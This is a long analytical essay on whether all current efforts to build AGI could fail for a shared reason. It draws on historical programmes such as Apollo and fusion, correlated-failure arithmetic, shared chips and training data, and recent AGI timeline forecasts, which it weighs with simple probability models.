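Alvey left a stronger research community and some durable results. At its 1988 vision conference, Chris Harris and Mike Stephens presented a method for finding corners in an image that a computer can recognise again from a different angle. Engineers used it for decades to stitch photographs together and track a camera's movement. Alvey is a weaker test of AI than the other two programmes because it aimed to strengthen an industry and never promised a thinking machine.

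### The bomb, the Moon and the genome

The Manhattan Project (1942–1946) cost about $2 billion at the time and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. It tested a bomb in July 1945. Apollo (1961–1972) cost about $25 billion, involved some 400,000 people at its peak and put astronauts on the Moon in 1969, within President Kennedy's deadline. *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 paper by Levin and Maas on when a similar project might produce AGI, estimates that each programme took about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year.

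Levin and Maas argue that even spending 40% of GDP would probably not have produced an atomic bomb in 1932. Nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission, so the government could not have known what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists understood fission well enough to divide the work into problems such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and thousands of people could work on them at once. Levin and Maas call this a large "surface area". Serious surprises remained. In 1944 the first design for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable, and the laboratory at Los Alamos had to reorganise around an alternative it already had.

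The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and finished two years early. It cost about $3 billion and involved some 2,800 researchers at 20 centres. They already had a method for reading DNA, so the main problem was to make it cheaper. One target was 25 cents per finished letter of DNA, and by late 2002 the cost was below 9 cents.

The Human Genome Project looks successful in large part because of how its leaders defined success. They declared the sequence complete in 2003 with about 8% of the genome missing, mostly repetitive stretches that the available machines could not read. Other researchers did not fill the gaps until 2022. New treatments came much more slowly than many enthusiasts had predicted. If the stated goal had been to cure common diseases, the same work would look like a partial failure.

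### Fusion and cancer

Physicists have spent more than 70 years trying to generate power from nuclear fusion, which joins light atoms to release energy. Their main measure of progress is the product of the fuel's density, its temperature and how long it holds its heat. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, experiments raised this figure about ten-thousandfold. In 1997 the European reactor JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power, using 24 megawatts to heat the fuel.

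Then progress on this measure stalled for the main type of reactor. The next big step needed a much larger machine, ITER, which Levin and Maas estimated would cost just under $2 billion a year during construction. Its partners signed the agreement in 2006, and in 2024 they scheduled the first experiments with full fusion fuel for 2039. In December 2022 an American laboratory using a different method got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, although the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Nobody sells fusion electricity yet. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, is funding research towards a society that uses it in 2050.

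Fusion is probably the most worrying precedent for AI, because its main measure of progress rose exponentially for three decades and then flattened when the next step became too large and slow. Training runs could also become too large and slow if they cost tens of billions of dollars each. But a data centre takes only a few years to build and can earn money from other work if the training run disappoints.

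The National Cancer Act of 1971 began the United States' "war on cancer" and authorised about $1.6 billion over three years. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. The National Cancer Institute now spends about $7 billion a year, and there is still no general cure, partly because cancer is many diseases. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991, then fell by about a third by 2022. Much of the decline came from people smoking less, but better treatment also helped. About nine in ten children with the most common childhood leukaemia now survive at least five years, compared with fewer than six in ten in the mid-1970s.

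### What separated the programmes

The table compares the programmes on four points. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably go the other way.

| Programme | Did scientists understand the basics at the start? | Was there a plain test of success? | Could sponsors measure progress? | Did early results pay for later work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No |
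| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fusion | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| War on cancer | No | No | Slowly | Only through public support |
| Fifth Generation | No | Only for speed | Only for speed | No |
| Strategic Computing | No | For the military products | Partly | Rarely |
| Alvey | No | No | Hardly | Rarely |
| AI today | Partly | Disputed | Yes, on tests | Yes, so far |

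Scientific understanding best distinguishes the successful programmes from the rest. Fusion had a clear goal and a good measure of progress, but physicists did not know how hot fuel would behave in a large reactor. Governments paid for all three successes from start to finish, so early income does not distinguish the two groups. Governments could do this because the work had a foreseeable end. Early income matters more when nobody knows how long the work will take.

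Today's AI developers understand their problem better than DARPA did in 1983 but less well than NASA did in 1961. They can forecast a larger model's prediction error quite well, but not which abilities it will have, and researchers disagree about whether AGI needs a new method. In 2020 Levin and Maas treated the lack of multibillion-dollar budgets as a sign that no laboratory had a convincing route to AGI. This year four American companies are together investing more than 2% of American GDP, over five times Apollo's peak share. By Levin and Maas's standard the route now looks convincing, but much of that money is for ordinary cloud services, and investors can misjudge the science, as DARPA did.

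AGI has no agreed test, and in that respect it is more like curing cancer than landing on the Moon. Engineers can still make progress without a test, but a change of goal is easier to hide. DARPA replaced the goal of machine intelligence with fast computing and continued its work. A laboratory that falls short of AGI could likewise claim that a profitable office assistant had always been its goal.

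AI developers can measure their progress far better than the 1980s programmes could. They get new scores every few weeks, across hundreds of tests, and can drop an idea that fails. But the scores are still an uncertain guide to how much progress is needed. Fusion researchers at least knew what value their measure had to reach, whereas nobody knows what score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would amount to AGI.

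The clearest advantage of today's efforts is revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic already have large revenues, while ICOT had almost no customers. A laboratory with revenue can survive several failed approaches, which a ten-year government plan may not allow. But revenue can also lead a laboratory to research what customers will pay for now, which may not be the ability still needed for AGI.

### How far the past can serve as a base rate

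A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. A simple way to estimate one from few cases is Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

chance of success = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

None of the three AI programmes succeeded, so the rule gives the next one a 1 in 5 chance of success. Counting all eight programmes, three of which succeeded, raises the chance to 4 in 10. Someone who thinks AGI is now mainly an engineering problem would count only the atomic bomb, Moon landing and human genome programmes, and get 4 in 5. The estimate depends almost entirely on which programmes seem similar to an AGI effort, and people disagree about that.

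The three AI programmes also overlap too much to count as three separate tests. *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) describes how Japan's announcement set off a worldwide race that lasted more than a decade. All three programmes put much of their AI effort into hand-written rules. If they count as a single failure, Laplace's rule gives the next programme a 1 in 3 chance of success instead of 1 in 5.

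The sample is also skewed towards memorable programmes. People remember the Moon landing and the Human Genome Project because they succeeded, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project because it was a famous disappointment, but many programmes with mixed results are forgotten. Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA may fail about 85% of the time, but DARPA deliberately chooses risky projects, so that figure would overstate the failure rate of government research in general.

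The 1980s programmes were also very small. Strategic Computing cost about $100 million a year, while 0.4% of American GDP in 1988 was about $21 billion, roughly 200 times as much. Even $21 billion a year could not have bought today's methods. In May 1991 a DARPA-supported parallel computer set a speed record of 8.6 billion calculations a second. A single AI chip from 2023 can do about 100,000 times as many, though at lower precision. These failures therefore show that money could not make up for missing ideas and slow computers, but they are weak evidence about what hundreds of billions of dollars can do with faster computers.

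Today's systems already do much of what the 1980s programmes aimed to achieve. They hold conversations, transcribe speech and write software, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. The engineers of the 1980s were right that such machines were possible, but most of the progress came decades after their governments had stopped funding the programmes. It came from systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and private companies paid for much of it.

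## Why all the efforts could fail together

The three AI programmes of the 1980s had different sponsors, but the same mistake, relying on hand-written rules, held back all three. Today's efforts are more numerous, but unless they would fail for separate reasons, their number doesn't make it safe to assume that one will succeed.

Suppose that n efforts each have a chance p of reaching AGI, and that no effort's result depends on another's. The chance that all of them fail is

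(1 − p)^n

Now suppose there is a chance q of a shared obstacle that would defeat everyone, such as a training method that cannot produce AGI at any scale. If the obstacle is absent, each effort succeeds independently with probability s. The chance that all fail is then

q + (1 − q)(1 − s)^n

A common-cause failure is the failure of many projects at once for one shared reason. In the table, each effort has a 30% chance of success in both cases. With a shared obstacle, q is 0.4 and s is 0.5, so each effort's chance is (1 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.3. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

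| Number of efforts | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a possible shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 3% | 40% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 40% |

Adding competitors cannot reduce the risk that every effort fails below q, the probability of the shared obstacle. Because that obstacle is possible, ten efforts give about as much protection as two or three independent ones. This can happen even if the efforts are not close copies of one another, since the correlation between any two results here is only about 0.29.

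Each failure would also be evidence that the remaining efforts would fail too. After three failures, the chance that the obstacle exists would rise from 40% to 84%, and a fourth effort's chance of success would drop from 30% to about 8%. If the efforts were independent, the fourth effort's chance would stay at 30%.

A similar problem, algorithmic monoculture, arises when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than noisy but independent judgements would. AI laboratories may face the same problem. Each has good reason to copy the most successful method, but if they all do, it becomes less likely that any of them will find a way around its limits.

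In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this increase is justified, because the firms were all filling the same job and a weak applicant should rank low at most of them.

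### What the efforts share

Nearly all leading models descend from the Transformer. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a model look back through a text for whatever bears on the next word. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces how developers have changed this mechanism across 59 model releases and finds that designs are diversifying. None of the six releases from 2022 and 2023 combined different kinds of attention or memory, but 17 of the 27 from 2026 did. Even so, all eleven of the high-scoring open-weight (publicly downloadable) models it compared in September 2026 kept a way to look up individual earlier tokens, as the original Transformer does. The paper relies on published designs, so it is a poor guide to the best American models.

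Ten of those eleven models also use a mixture-of-experts approach, which divides part of each model into many small networks and runs only a few of them for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common recipe for large models, with some open questions, such as whether the small networks should differ in size.

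Most of this variety concerns how efficiently a model runs or how well it handles long texts, so it would help little if today's training method cannot produce some ability that AGI needs. Genewein and colleagues think the method could reach its "natural" limits by the end of the decade, though they consider it just as possible that progress continues without major blockers. Such a limit would probably affect all the leading laboratories at about the same time.

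**Published research** spreads good designs quickly. Kyle Chan told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that DeepSeek developed a form of attention that needs less computation because it consults only selected parts of a text, and that its Chinese competitor Z.ai adopted it. One of Z.ai's newer models combines DeepSeek's design with one from Moonshot, while Kimi K3 uses an older DeepSeek design. Publication helps every laboratory that reads the papers, but it also draws them towards the same ideas. American companies have become more secretive as costs have grown. This could make their research more independent, though several of them could still be secretly trying the same thing.

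**Chips** come from very few places. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC controls about 90% of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing. It also estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world total because most of the world's AI chips were used for other things. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories to take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the world makes. With capital spending on AI already near $1 trillion a year, speeding up production would take dramatic economic changes. So even laboratories with no technical ideas in common could slow down together.

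**Training data** overlaps because most developers start from the same public internet. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Spiro suggests that overlapping data and similar fine-tuning and architecture may all contribute, but does not separate their effects.

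Part of that correlation comes from how Spiro measures error. If two forecasters independently give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 70 points in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the broader point that models agree "too much" only relative to a baseline of expected agreement, and that changing the baseline can drastically change the conclusion.

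Kim and colleagues avoid some of this problem by looking at which wrong answer models choose on multiple-choice tests. In one set of 71 models, pairs that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. But some of this agreement could arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models seem to share errors, because they would be marked wrong when they agreed on the right answer.

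Models clearly have much in common, but this is only indirect evidence about whether efforts to build AGI would fail together. Two laboratories whose models make the same mistakes today may still find different ways to correct them.

**Benchmarks** give laboratories a reason to work on the same problems. A high score on a well-known test attracts customers and investors, and South Korea measures its national teams' models against the world's best. If the popular tests leave out something essential to AGI, most efforts will neglect it.

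AI judges could make this worse. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted the mistakes they shared. It also underrated stronger models because it failed to recognise correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. A laboratory that relied on such a judge might reject a model that had overcome the shared weakness.

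**Copying** links the efforts most directly. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, but Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say a crackdown on distillation now threatens to slow Chinese developers further.

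Chinese laboratories count as separate efforts to build AGI, though not as fully independent ones. Kyle Chan argues that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent, and that these laboratories' published work contains genuine innovations that American researchers recognise. If they could reach AGI only by copying a successful rival, they would add nothing to the chance that somebody succeeds.

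### What makes the efforts less alike

Adding one laboratory with a different method can reduce the risk that every effort fails much more than adding another conventional one. In the earlier illustration, nine efforts have a 40.1% chance of all failing, and adding a tenth of the same kind lowers that chance by less than 0.1 percentage points. If the tenth effort instead uses a method that the shared obstacle does not affect, and that method has only a 10% chance of working, the risk falls to about 36%.

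Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, wants to be an effort of this kind. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the rush to build larger models had led everyone to do the same thing, leaving "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". The company had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, but Sutskever said those rivals spend heavily on serving customers and developing products. Proving a new idea may also take fewer chips than building the best possible product. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64.

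Patel objected that researchers recognised the Transformer's importance only as they tested it at larger and larger scales, so a small company with 50 ideas and less computing power might not know which one to pursue. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest algorithmic gains appear only at scale supports the objection. Sutskever's company therefore makes the field's ideas more diverse but might still need a great many chips to confirm a good one. Yann LeCun's work on world models is another separate approach, and a third may be growing in China.

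*China’s Embodied AI* (2025), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Chinese government support for AI in robots and drones, partly as a route to AGI that differs from the large models popular in the United States. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. If AGI requires experience of the physical world, this work could succeed where text-based training fails. However, the two countries' approaches overlap, since Google DeepMind and other American companies also train models for robots.

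China's constraints differ too. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, so an American power shortage would hardly affect it. Export controls have pushed its laboratories towards efficient models and domestic chips. Domestic chips made up nearly 41% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. If China could make enough of its own chips, it would be much less exposed to trouble at TSMC. For now, its factories cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the workaround wastes many chips and raises costs.

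It is less clear how much of the Chinese effort is aimed at AGI, because Beijing emphasizes putting AI to use. Osaji's *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026) describes a strategy built on cheap, open-weight models meant for other countries to adopt. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds a more mixed picture, with AGI becoming a higher priority for Beijing but not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley. A country can still reach AGI while aiming at something else, but it is less likely to pay for risky research that only AGI would justify.

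One success would refute the claim, so a supporter has to explain why the American companies, the Chinese laboratories and the small outsiders would all fall short, including any that start while the present efforts continue. An obstacle that stops nine laboratories out of ten is not enough. There may be even more ways around an obstacle to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to it from AGI: larger systems, new methods, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves itself. Developers could pursue all four at once, though every route needs chips.

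### Causes outside the laboratory

Governments could agree to stop, which would leave the sponsors without AGI. This would not strictly be a plateau, because the effort would have ended, and it would not be evidence of diminishing returns.

No agreement to halt AGI development looks close. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. The essays in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. Two contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems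 easier to tell apart from civilian ones. That might make competition safer, but it would not stop anyone from building AGI.

Chip production is concentrated in a handful of factories. If governments ever wanted a halt, they could enforce it by restricting those factories' sales, which would be far easier than inspecting every laboratory's software.

A government might also try to stop a rival by force. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that leaders could order a preventive attack if they believed, even wrongly, that a rival was close to a decisive advantage. Cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations would be harder to trace than an air strike. An attack on one country would leave its rivals' efforts intact, but retaliation could damage the attacker's laboratories too.

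Public backlash is more likely to move AI development to other countries than to end it, unless opposition spreads to every country with a serious effort, perhaps after a major accident. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Countries might respond differently, as they did with nuclear power. Italy closed its reactors after the Chernobyl disaster and Germany shut its last ones in 2023, but France kept most of its reactors and China built dozens.

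A financial crash would hit the American laboratories together, since they depend on many of the same investors, customers and cloud companies. China's programme would suffer less if the state kept paying, and embodied AI is a key target of the state's new $138 billion venture capital fund. If American data centre owners went bankrupt, a buyer could get their chips cheaply and keep using them. A crash could therefore set back the field's growth by several years without ending the attempt to build AGI.

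War over Taiwan would be more damaging because it could stop the supply of new chips for almost everyone. Epoch AI estimates that factories make a chip's processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so deliveries would largely stop within about four months. Laboratories could keep using the chips they had and move some from serving customers to research. But a long interruption at TSMC is one of the few events that could stop computing power from growing worldwide, the condition under which progress halts in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

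These risks come on top of the chance of a technical obstacle. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an agreement, a backlash, a crash and a war each had a 5% chance of stopping every effort for a long time. If they were independent, the chance of at least one stopping every effort would be 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. Together with a 40% chance of a technical obstacle, that would raise q to 51%. The total would be lower if the causes tended to occur together, as a war over Taiwan and a financial crash very probably would.

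## Weighing failure against expectations of rapid progress

Many forecasters expect AGI within a few years, and anyone who thinks every effort will fall short has to address their arguments. In November 2026, some of the best-known forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier, largely because AI seems to be speeding up its own development.

### The main forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. On 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. That is a stricter standard than AGI, which only has to match skilled people. They also think AI will probably become good enough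 in 2027 that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

The group's main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then made simple extrapolations from several recent trends, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated and the productivity gains its staff report, and got arrival dates for the automated researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median arrival date was February 2027.

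The methods agree closely, but they are not independent forecasts. Much of the data comes from one company, and some of it is employees' impressions of their own productivity. The simple methods all extend a recent trend, so they could not have predicted a plateau. The filtered model uses only runs that the group considered very unlikely until METR published. Lifland and colleagues admit they wrote quickly and may have made errors, but they doubt these would change the overall picture.

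*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Both groups were probably responding to the same signs that AI is accelerating research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a broader survey, points to much later dates. It reports the views of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

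The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' two answers gives a rough chance of AGI by 2039:

0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

The experts' answers imply about an 80% chance of no AGI by then. Part of that 80% may come from the question's wording, because a panellist could think AGI exists and still expect colleagues to deny it. The institute had already corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its earlier report on the same panel, after the blogger titotal explained an error involving this kind of question.

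The survey also closed before most of the striking results of 2026. The median expert expected the best time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. (虎嗅网 gives only 70 minutes for GPT-6, a later model, at the same success rate, but that figure is doubtful because it is so far below METR's.) The panel would probably choose earlier dates today, but they would have to be far earlier to agree with the AI Futures Project's.

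### Dates that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland thought there was an even chance of AGI. Some early entries use looser definitions.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
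| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. The medians were later because AGI could arrive decades later than expected but not decades earlier.

Forecast dates moved later during 2025. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the scenario's problems should have been clear from the start.

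The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both medians back toward earlier dates, by about a year and a half, because METR's time horizon was doubling faster than the forecasters had assumed and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. By November, METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research had undermined the assumption behind the later dates.

The forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, which suggests that they follow the evidence rather than only postponing, as the planners of fusion power have done. It also suggests that a few months of data can shift their answer by years. Progress has been closer to the pace of their AI 2027 scenario than Marcus's remark suggests. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By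 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the figure at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

In the August forecasts, Lifland gave even odds that AI could replace a leading company's software engineers by January 2030, but a 10% chance that this would not happen before October 2070, even if development went as fast as technically possible. A forecaster can therefore expect rapid progress and still take a plateau of several decades seriously.

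### A position between the extremes

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They reject both the idea that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and the wish to fit AI into institutions as they are. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, new medicines will still have to wait for clinical trials, so the useful question is how to make trials faster. Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

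Most of this is compatible with AGI arriving soon, since a laboratory could build it years before hospitals had reorganised around it. Kapoor and colleagues' doubts about open-ended work matter more to the claim that every effort will fall short. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. If later models do no better, AI may keep speeding up only the parts of research that a program can check. But the results date from July, before the strongest models of the autumn, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly.

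### The record on both sides

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI too early for more than sixty years. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) also includes Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast of computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. The archive collects only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't be used to estimate how often such predictions fail.

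The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes successes, though it selects the most prominent predictions. Of the five predictions it had settled by September, the only one that came true was that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failed predictions included Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

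Some of these predictions were late rather than wrong. Simon and Allen Newell said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. Another miss in the ledger is Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. AI's share of the code at Anthropic passed 80% in May 2026.

Predictions that AI would stall, or would take decades to reach a given level, have done badly in recent years. Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest problems to resist AI for at least several years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September 2026.

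Experts were furthest off about unsolved problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving something as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The researchers' median was about 28 years too late, an error almost as large as Simon and Newell's about chess, which was too early. As late as November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported that the median expert gave only a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

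Todd scored several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the past 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

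Accurate forecasts over a year or two do not settle who is right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines 421 people's predictions for 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue of $16 billion a year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Those who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected this later. Lifland and the economist Ege Erdil, for example, disagree about AGI mainly because they disagree about how much high test scores mean.

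### Incentives and selection

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of models. Their predictions also help them raise money. In January 2025 their statements implied about a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, but they didn't clearly define AGI, which makes the predictions hard to disprove. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that such promises skew many debates about how AI affects society. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), the political scientist Jon Lindsay finds the excitement itself suspicious, not least because definitions of AGI vary so much.

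Independent forecasters have incentives too. The AI Futures Project is known for a scenario named after 2027 and wants governments and companies to slow AI down. An early date makes that case more urgent. Kapoor and colleagues presented their view when they announced a new research organisation built around it. Superforecasters have less at stake, but they earned their reputation by forecasting near-term events, and 80,000 Hours warns that this skill may not carry over to something radically new.

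These incentives justify checking a forecaster's argument, but not rejecting it. Company leaders had the strongest reason to exaggerate, yet by Todd's scoring their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters'.

### How to weigh the evidence

A fair assessment starts with a fixed definition and date, so this section keeps the standard of matching skilled humans and sets the deadline at the end of 2040. That date allows for the several years of delay that slower growth in computing power could cause. Even so, missing the deadline would not prove that progress had plateaued, because AGI might arrive in 2042.

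For each piece of evidence, one should then ask how much likelier it is if a plateau is coming than if it is not. The odds of a plateau change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a plateau is coming / chance of the evidence if not)

The chances in this table are rough guesses to show the method.

| Evidence | If a plateau is coming | If not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon still growing tenfold a year in November 2026 | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |
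| Anthropic's progress about twice as fast as before | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Best AI failing over four fifths of freelance projects in July 2026 | 90% | 70% | 1.29 |
| OpenAI's revenue flat for two months | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| AGI predictions from the 1960s and 1970s failing | 95% | 95% | 1 |

The rapid growth of the time horizon counts against a plateau, but only moderately, because progress today would look much the same if a plateau began in 2031. Early AGI predictions would have failed whether or not a plateau is coming, so their failure is evidence about forecasters and hardly any about AI. The failures on freelance work have a ratio above one, which favours a plateau, but only weakly, since a technology on its way to AGI also fails at many things before it succeeds.

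Multiplying all the ratios gives 0.64, which would turn even odds of a plateau into a 39% chance. But multiplying them is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and the first two both reflect the same rapid improvement in models. Leaving out Anthropic's acceleration to avoid counting that improvement twice raises the chance to 56%, making a plateau more likely than not.

### Turning yearly chances into a forecast

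Another approach is to estimate the chance of AGI in each year, assuming it has not arrived before. Suppose the chance is 15% a year from 2027 to 2030, while computing power is still growing fast, and 4% a year for the ten years after that. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2040 is then

0.85^4 × 0.96^10 = 0.522 × 0.665 ≈ 0.35

The table varies both rates.

| Yearly chance, 2027–2030 | Then 1% a year | Then 4% a year | Then 10% a year |
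|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 28% |
| 15% | 47% | 35% | 18% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% |

A one-point change matters more in the later rate than in the early rate, because the later rate applies for ten years instead of four. Raising the later rate from 4% to 5% lowers the chance of no AGI by about 3.5 points, while raising the early rate from 15% to 16% lowers it by only 1.6. But the early rate is the more important assumption in practice, because people disagree far more about the next few years. Halving the early rate raises the chance of no AGI to 49%, and doubling it lowers the chance to 16%. Halving or doubling the later rate gives 43% or 23%.

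If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, that year alone has a 35% to 65% chance of success. With the other rates unchanged, the chance of no AGI by 2040 falls to between 14% and 27%. The panel's answers from the spring correspond to a steady chance of about 1.7% a year, which gives an 80% chance of no AGI by 2039.

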